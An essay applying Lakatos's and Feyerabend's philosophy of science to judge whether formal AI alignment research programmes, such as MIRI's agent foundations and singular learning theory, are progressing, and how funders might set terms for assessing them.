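Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated these quantities exactly for a network that compresses six numbers into two and then approximately reconstructs them. One can draw the network's main weights as six arrows in a plane. They analysed several arrangements of these arrows, including a pentagon, in which the sixth arrow has length zero, and a hexagon. The pentagon has a λ of 7 and a squared error of 0.06874, while the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a squared error of 0.04819.

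With 100 examples, the hexagon's better fit improves its score by about 1.0 (the formula uses half the squared error), but its complexity worsens the score by 6.9. With 10,000 examples, the better fit improves the score by 103, while the complexity worsens it by 13.8. A Bayesian learner should therefore move from pentagons to hexagons as the number of examples grows. Chen and colleagues report that the main transition they predicted occurred. Ordinary training, which is not Bayesian, also moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss.

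Exact calculations are not feasible for larger networks. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and then an induction circuit, which helps it use earlier parts of a text to predict what comes next.

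This probably does not count as predicting the stages. The theory did not specify how many there would be, when they would come or what the model would learn in each, and researchers had already discovered induction circuits. The estimate also rises in some stages and falls in others. It would be expected to rise under the simple trade-off, but Hoogland and colleagues allow that smaller terms in the formula may matter too, which makes the theory harder to refute. They describe the connection between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as an analogy.

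The programme has a clear positive heuristic, which *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states as a recipe: model training as ideal Bayesian learning, use the theory to predict stages, and test the predictions on real networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain how small networks shift between memorising and generalising, but the explanation came after the observations.

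In bigger models, researchers have so far used λ more for measurement than for prediction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as useful for detecting transitions during training and for comparing models that have the same loss. However, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that researchers cannot determine from these measurements alone which computation has changed.

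### Who can claim these successes

The two theories with the most exact results, on belief states and on polygons, came from physics and statistics. Alignment researchers then applied them to neural networks. A defender of agent theory could give the programme's positive heuristic some of the credit, because the wish for a theory of AI systems led people in and around alignment to look for useful mathematics in other fields.

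A critic can reply that a confirmed prediction supports the theory that implies it. Someone could derive the fractal and the switch from pentagons to hexagons without knowing about MIRI's definitions, infra-Bayesianism or natural latents, and neither result involves an agent with goals. Lakatos took a similar view of Prout's followers, whose idea about atomic weights succeeded because of research they had not done.

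The critic seems right about the specific agendas. Kosoy's has the best claim in principle because it is based on learning theory, but its theorems are about how well an agent performs, not what a network represents. Belief states have an older connection with agents, since theories of decision-making under incomplete information also use them, but those theories belong as much to engineers and economists as to alignment researchers.

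One can also count all the formal alignment agendas as a single programme, with the results on belief states among its best successes. But success in one part of a broad programme does not support every other part. For example, finding a fractal in a transformer's activations is no evidence that Löb's theorem matters for AI safety.

Agent theory has a stronger claim to the world-model theorem, because the result depends on the agent's goals. In the same environment, an agent with long-term goals needs a world model, while a short-sighted one does not. Even so, Richens and colleagues built mainly on reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. The natural-abstractions agenda appears in their paper only through a reference to Wentworth's discussion of the good regulator theorem.

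## When a verdict of degeneration is justified

Suppose someone has stated a programme's core, traced its repairs and found no novel successes. Researchers could leave the programme, funders could stop paying for it, or everyone could carry on while admitting that it is going badly. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, argued that Lakatos had no good way to choose among these responses.

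### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend thought that any fixed rule of scientific method would condemn some of the best science. His main example was Galileo, who in his view broke Popper's rules, used dubious rhetorical tricks and made progress by doing so. He dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to Lakatos as a "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist". The joke contained an argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma:

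1. Perhaps the criterion tells people what to do. Scientists should then leave degenerating programmes and funders should stop supporting them. But such programmes sometimes recover, so the rule would kill some that were about to. Lakatos had criticised Popper's rule for the same fault.
2. Perhaps the criterion only describes how a programme is doing. Then nobody has to act on it, and it is hard to distinguish from having no rule. Feyerabend compared it to a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone.

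Lakatos chose the second option. He said that philosophers should appraise research programmes but not advise scientists. On his view, scientists may stay in a degenerating programme as long as they openly admit its failures. He did not keep to this in his 1971 essay on the history of science, where he also said that journals should reject such scientists' papers and foundations should refuse to fund them. He planned a reply to *Against Method* but died in 1974 without writing it. His surviving letters to Feyerabend contain many joking threats but do not resolve the dilemma, which is still open according to the encyclopedia.

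The police analogy makes the second option look worse than it is. A credit rating does not oblige a bank to refuse a loan, but it affects the terms. Similarly, an appraisal can affect how much money a programme gets or how many students join it. The first option is also less harsh if funders can reduce a grant instead of ending it, since a small programme can still recover.

A funder who uses Lakatos's criterion has to assume that programmes which have been progressing are more likely to succeed in future, just as credit ratings are useful only if borrowers with poor ratings default more often. Lakatos urged Popper to accept "a whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle linking a theory's past successes to its truth. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos needed the same principle for his own method. A few famous cases from the history of physics cannot show how reliable such a principle is.

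The criterion once served Lakatos's own circle badly. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, appraised two programmes that tried to explain why some groups score higher than others on IQ tests, one by heredity and the other by environment. He judged the environmentalist programme to be degenerating compared with its rival. In 1987 James Flynn published data from fourteen countries showing that scores had risen massively from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain this, because the higher scorers were the children or grandchildren of the lower scorers.

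Flynn's data showed that environment can produce very large differences, and they put the supposedly degenerating programme ahead, though they do not establish what causes any particular gap between groups living at the same time. Lakatos's method allows for such reversals, but the encyclopedia calls this one at least a bit embarrassing. Urbach compared what the two programmes had achieved by 1974, before anyone had assembled Flynn's evidence. Halving the environmentalists' budget would have been a much easier mistake for a funder to correct than closing their departments.

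### Programmes that nobody can test yet

Lakatos asked for confirmed predictions only intermittently, and Feyerabend replied by asking "why not wait a bit longer?" Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, blames part of the difficulty on having only two categories. If nobody can build the instruments to test a programme's predictions, he argues, it is neither progressing nor degenerating. He calls it *stagnant* if it meets four conditions:

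- Researchers in the field agree that it has gone too long without empirical success to count as progressive.
- No rival is doing better.
- The obstacle lies outside the programme, for example in the cost of experiments, and not in false predictions or a badly posed question.
- The problem is too important to abandon.

His examples come from fundamental physics. Some theories predict particles with energies of around 10¹⁵ GeV. Present colliders reach roughly 10⁴ GeV, and a proposed successor might reach 10⁵ GeV in some forty years. Such a theory could be correct, and the people working on it could be doing everything well, without anyone being able to find out for centuries.

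The category of stagnation usefully separates a lack of instruments from a lack of ideas. Branahl does not count a programme as stagnant if observations accumulate and nobody can explain them, because the fault then lies with the theory.

Branahl's other conditions are less satisfactory. He measures a problem's importance partly by how much funding and how many researchers it attracts, so a programme could meet this condition by being fashionable. A funder that applied it would be treating its own past grants as evidence of importance. Branahl also says that nobody can evaluate a stagnant programme, but then claims that the diagnosis confirms that the method is sound and promising. If nobody can evaluate the programme, the diagnosis gives no reason for confidence in its method.

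Some of agent theory is stagnant in Branahl's sense. Nobody can yet test a theory about trusting a vastly more capable successor, because no such successor exists. But a lack of instruments does not explain why nobody has proved that an agent using logical induction would approve the right successors, since mathematicians can work on that problem now. Either the problem is very hard or their approach is wrong, and calling the work stagnant does not help to decide which.

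String theory is the best-known example of a highly mathematical programme that people have had to judge without decisive tests. In this theory, the basic objects in nature are tiny extended strings, not points, and different vibrations of a string appear to us as different particles. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, divide the programme into Lakatos's components. The hard core contains the extended objects, quantum mechanics and supersymmetry, which pairs up two basic classes of particle. The protective belt includes the assumption that the theory's extra dimensions are too small for us to observe. The positive heuristic is to explain the variety of particles, derive the constants of nature and unite gravity with the other forces.

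For a time string theorists hoped to calculate the constants from first principles, but they found that the theory allows an immense number of combinations. Some of them then proposed that there are many universes, each with its own constants. Johansson and Matsubara regard this as a typical degenerating move, since nothing in the core called for many universes and no testable prediction followed. They conclude that string theory is degenerating by Lakatos's criterion. But they also say that one can't use the criterion to rank string theory against its competitors, because there have been no tests. Branahl classes string theory as stagnant, along with other theories of quantum gravity.

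The verdict also depends on what one counts as string theory. Johansson and Matsubara leave out uses of its mathematics in other fields, including a striking success in geometry. In 1991 a group of physicists used string theory to predict how many curves of various kinds lie on a certain geometrical object. One of their numbers, 317,206,375, differed from the result of a calculation by two mathematicians, who then found an error in their computer program. The corrected calculation gave the same number as the physicists' prediction. This meets Hallett's conditions for progress in mathematics, but it is not evidence that matter consists of strings.

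It is hard to say even whether string theory has recovered from an earlier failure. Around 1970 it was a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Most researchers left when quantum field theory explained that force better. The few who stayed reinterpreted string theory as a theory of gravity, and it became the dominant programme in its field. This was a major recovery if a programme is defined by its core alone, but if the problem is also part of its identity, the original programme ended and researchers applied its mathematics to a different problem.

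Johansson and Matsubara read Lakatos as saying that people should abandon a programme only for a progressive rival. They see no such rival to string theory, so they do not advise string theorists to leave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Lakatos held this view, since he seems to have thought that people could reasonably give up Marxism without another theory of capitalism's fate to replace it. In alignment there is a practical reason to accept giving up a programme without a rival, because engineers who rely on a bad theory of when a system is safe may be worse off than engineers who know they have none.

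### The unit, the rival and the period

A verdict on agent theory depends on similar choices. The table gives some verdicts that a judge could defend from the cases already described.

| What one judges | Compared with | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to logical counterfactuals | Agents that learn from repeated trials | The past decade | Degenerating, because most repairs only remove one bad case |
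| Infra-Bayesianism | Earlier theories of learning in games | 2020–2025 | Progressive as mathematics |
| Work on trusting successors | Earlier attempts to deal with logical uncertainty | 2013–2016 | Progressive, because of logical induction |
| The same work | What it set out to do | 2016–2026 | Doubtful, because the original question is still open |
| All mathematical work on agents and networks | Explanations based on imitation | 2023–2026 | Progressive, mostly because of theories from other fields |

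Critics will tend to choose a narrow unit of assessment, which can be unfair because every healthy programme contains formalisms that failed. Defenders will tend to choose a broad one, but a large enough field will always have a success somewhere, so this can be unfair too. It seems best to choose the unit that fits the decision the verdict will inform. Someone deciding whether to renew a grant for work on logical counterfactuals needs to judge that work, and the success of belief-state experiments is irrelevant. A student deciding whether to learn the mathematics of agents has reason to consider the whole field.

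A verdict of degeneration should usually be about a research programme rather than an institution. Lakatos remarked that no theory of rationality could explain why Mendel's genetics disappeared from Soviet Russia in the 1950s. Trofim Lysenko, who opposed the theory, had Stalin's favour and persecuted the Mendelians, while the theory was doing well in other countries. A rich or loyal institution can also sustain a programme that has stopped producing anything. Yet most published judgements of agent foundations are about an institution, MIRI.

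### What a funder and MIRI concluded

The most careful outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. In 2016 its technical advisers and several outside academics reviewed some of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda was less likely to reduce the risks of advanced AI than other research it might fund. It compared the reviewed work to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly to recognize MIRI's role in drawing attention to the subject.

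MIRI released *Logical Induction* that same September. In late 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had reviewed the paper very positively. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It also said that it had since made more grants to other safety work, so a larger grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others.

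The same funder reached different conclusions about the same institute little more than a year apart. It had good reason to change its view, because a major result had appeared, but anyone who stopped assessing the institute in the summer of 2016 would have missed that result. The second grant also shows how a funder can act on a low opinion of a programme's chances without closing it. It can give a modest share of its budget to work it expects to fail, provided success would be valuable enough and other grants cover the more likely cases.

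In July 2017, Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, published his own assessment of MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs. He agreed that a deep theoretical understanding would be useful, but thought it unlikely that this work would apply to the systems people would build. He noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI supported it, and thought Paul Christiano's approach was more promising. Christiano wanted to use machine learning, much as it already existed, to train systems to reason in ways people would endorse. Dewey stressed his uncertainty and still favoured some support for MIRI.

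Dewey's argument is mainly about relevance and rivals. A programme could produce many novel theorems and still fail his test because none of them applied to real systems. It could also pass for a while without any new results if its rivals looked worse. Lakatos's criterion measures whether a programme produces novel results, and a funder needs both kinds of information.

MIRI's own statements concern at least two programmes. In November 2018 Nate Soares, its executive director, announced new research directions alongside agent foundations, and said that MIRI would keep most of the new results private by default. The aim was to become less confused about the subject without helping others to build dangerous systems. Lakatos let people continue with a struggling programme only if they were open about its record, but MIRI's policy prevented outsiders from checking the record of the unpublished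 work.

In December 2020 MIRI reported disappointing progress on its new directions, which were private research, and said it was moving away from them. This is close to the honesty Lakatos asked for, although MIRI did not publish enough for others to learn why the work had failed. The announcement was about the private research, so it was not a verdict on logical induction or embedded agency.

In January 2024 MIRI said that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe unless governments slowed the development of AI. Its agent foundations researchers left that year, and some continued their work elsewhere. The announcement does not prove that their ideas had failed, because even a programme that is progressing steadily can have too little time.

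### Is the rival solving the same problem?

Most alignment researchers now train, test and inspect existing models, and this work is the obvious rival to agent theory. Some people think it is winning. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems remain.

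John Wentworth, whose own agenda is natural abstractions, makes nearly the opposite claim in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argues that most of the field is busy because it has chosen easy problems, and he compares it to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

He illustrates how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and funders continue to pay him. Anyone can see his results, but nobody can easily measure whether they have made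 AI safer. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth adds that newcomers often flinch from a hard problem within seconds of seeing that they have nowhere to start, and then find reasons to work on something else. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of someone with a physics PhD, and thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the current field.

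This is Lakatos's charge of a degenerating problem-shift, directed at the experimental mainstream, but the evidence for it is weak. Wentworth says he will mostly take the claim about easy problems as given, and he refers readers to other posts for the arguments. He also admits that the easy problems might be the right ones, since his model of selection would produce the same field either way. The model therefore explains how a field could drift unnoticed, but it is not evidence that this field has drifted.

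Theorists also have an incentive to choose tractable problems, since a mathematician who proves a theorem about logical uncertainty has a result to show and one who spends years failing to define trust does not. A separate community of physicists might be even more prone to drift toward such problems, because fewer outsiders would be there to ask whether the problems mattered.

Two later reviews on the page disagree about the post's value. One reviewer thinks much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation, and says he is wrong about checkable facts such as the technical background of people in the MATS mentoring programme. The other finds the account of flinching insightful but questions the assumption that alignment is a field meant to solve one given problem. This reviewer suggests that researchers might do better by following their curiosity towards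 a deep scientific understanding. If that is right, departing from the original problem is not in itself a fault, and both Lakatos and Wentworth ask the wrong question.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published a retrospective on the field in 2026. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to it, summarises his main complaint as a failure to recognise that science advances through new concepts, which link together and eventually replace the old way of describing a subject. In a later post, *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that researchers who adopted what he calls "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading companies push towards artificial general intelligence in the name of safety. The community had planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities, but according to Ngo, the distinction between alignment and capabilities research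 has since lost most of its meaning.

If Ngo is right, the rival has produced many results but has also made its original problem more urgent. Lakatos's criterion would not capture that harm, because it covers only successful predictions and solved problems, not what else they make possible. But the harm would not show that agent theory is any better. Critics can also reply that the companies might have advanced just as fast without help from alignment researchers, and that MIRI's original ambitions included building a powerful AI itself.

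A defender of theory can use Ngo's view of science to argue for more time. New concepts seldom arrive within the term of a grant, and people looking for them may have nothing to publish for years. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the final equations. A critic may answer that intelligence is too messy for a theory as simple as Newton's. The defender can reply that motion also looked messy before Newton, so we can infer little from present confusion about how simple the eventual theory will be. This is a fair reply, but it applies equally to subjects in which nobody ever found a simple theory. The argument therefore justifies some patience with any young programme, but gives no reason to prefer this one.

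The choice of rival depends on whether one accepts the formal programme's hard core, the belief that justified confidence requires theory. Someone who accepts it will say that the mainstream is solving a different problem, however well its models behave, while a doubter will say that the mainstream has nearly solved the only problem. Lakatos's method cannot settle this by itself, because it allows each side to protect its core. Observers can still ask each side for a result the other did not expect, such as a failure of current training methods that a theorist specified in advance.

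### Patience with a deadline

Prout's idea about atomic weights recovered roughly half a century after Stas gave it up, and Urbach's verdict stood for thirteen years. Advice to be patient makes sense only if a late success is still worth having. If dangerous AI systems may arrive within a decade, a theory of how to make them safe could come too late to be useful.

Suppose a programme needs ten years of preparation and then has a 2 per cent chance of success each year. Its chance of succeeding within forty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, and its chance within five years is zero. A funder who thinks a five-year deadline and a forty-year deadline are equally likely should put the chance of a timely success at about 23 per cent. These invented figures show how much the deadline can matter even when nobody has changed their opinion of the research.

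Short timelines therefore make it riskier to wait for a programme to deliver, but they don't make the programme more degenerate or its rivals adequate substitutes. If the theory is necessary, a lack of time to develop it is a reason to slow the construction of powerful systems. *How hard a problem is alignment* comes close to this position from a more optimistic starting point. It estimates that alignment is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent done and not on track to be finished in time. It recommends more than doubling the field's rate of growth and, if possible, gaining more time.

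Uncertainty about the deadline favours spreading the money. If the deadline is likely to be near, most of the money should go to work that could help within a few years, while theory can keep a share that reflects the chance of a more distant one. Closing a theoretical programme completely saves little money and may be hard to reverse, because the few people who understand the work will move to other jobs. In a group as small as Kosoy's, losing two or three researchers could end the programme.

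Calendar years may also become a poor measure of research time. Demski already has Claude do much of his mathematics. If AI systems become reliable at mathematics, work that would have taken a decade may take much less time. The bottleneck would then be deciding which definitions are right, which faster proofs would not resolve.

### Agreeing on the terms beforehand

A funder can avoid some of these disputes by writing down the unit, the rival and the period before the work begins. The table shows possible terms for two of the programmes discussed earlier. The periods are only examples.

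| | Trust in successors | Estimating rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Decision-making based on logical induction | ARC's methods for estimating a network's behaviour from its structure |
| Rival | Testing successors, or limiting which changes an AI may make to itself | Importance sampling |
| Period | Four years | Two years |
| Success | A proof that an agent approves a more capable successor when it should, with a usable bound on its errors | Greater accuracy for the same amount of computation on a trained language model |
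| Partial success | A new result that researchers outside alignment use | The same advantage on a small trained network |
| Failure | Further results that hold only in the limit | Methods that still work only on random networks |

The researchers should have a chance to correct the funder's reading of their core, and people with no stake in the programme should judge the result. The funder should also say what will follow from each outcome. If the programme fails, the funder might halve the grant, leaving enough for one or two people to continue. This would answer part of Feyerabend's objection, because the verdict would have consequences but the programme could still recover.

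Fixed terms can tempt researchers to promise only what they already know how to do, and part of ARC's target was something it already knew how to do. A funder can reduce the problem by asking an outsider to propose the test, or by paying more for ambitious targets and not treating every missed one as a disgrace. It could also pay researchers to write up what they tried and why it failed. Alice's months on a hard problem would then help the next person who takes it up, and the funder would have something to judge besides Bob's small results.

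The terms should not prevent researchers from changing the problem, since a new one may be better. But researchers should announce the change when they make it, explain why someone outside the programme would care about the new problem, and record that they did not solve the old one.
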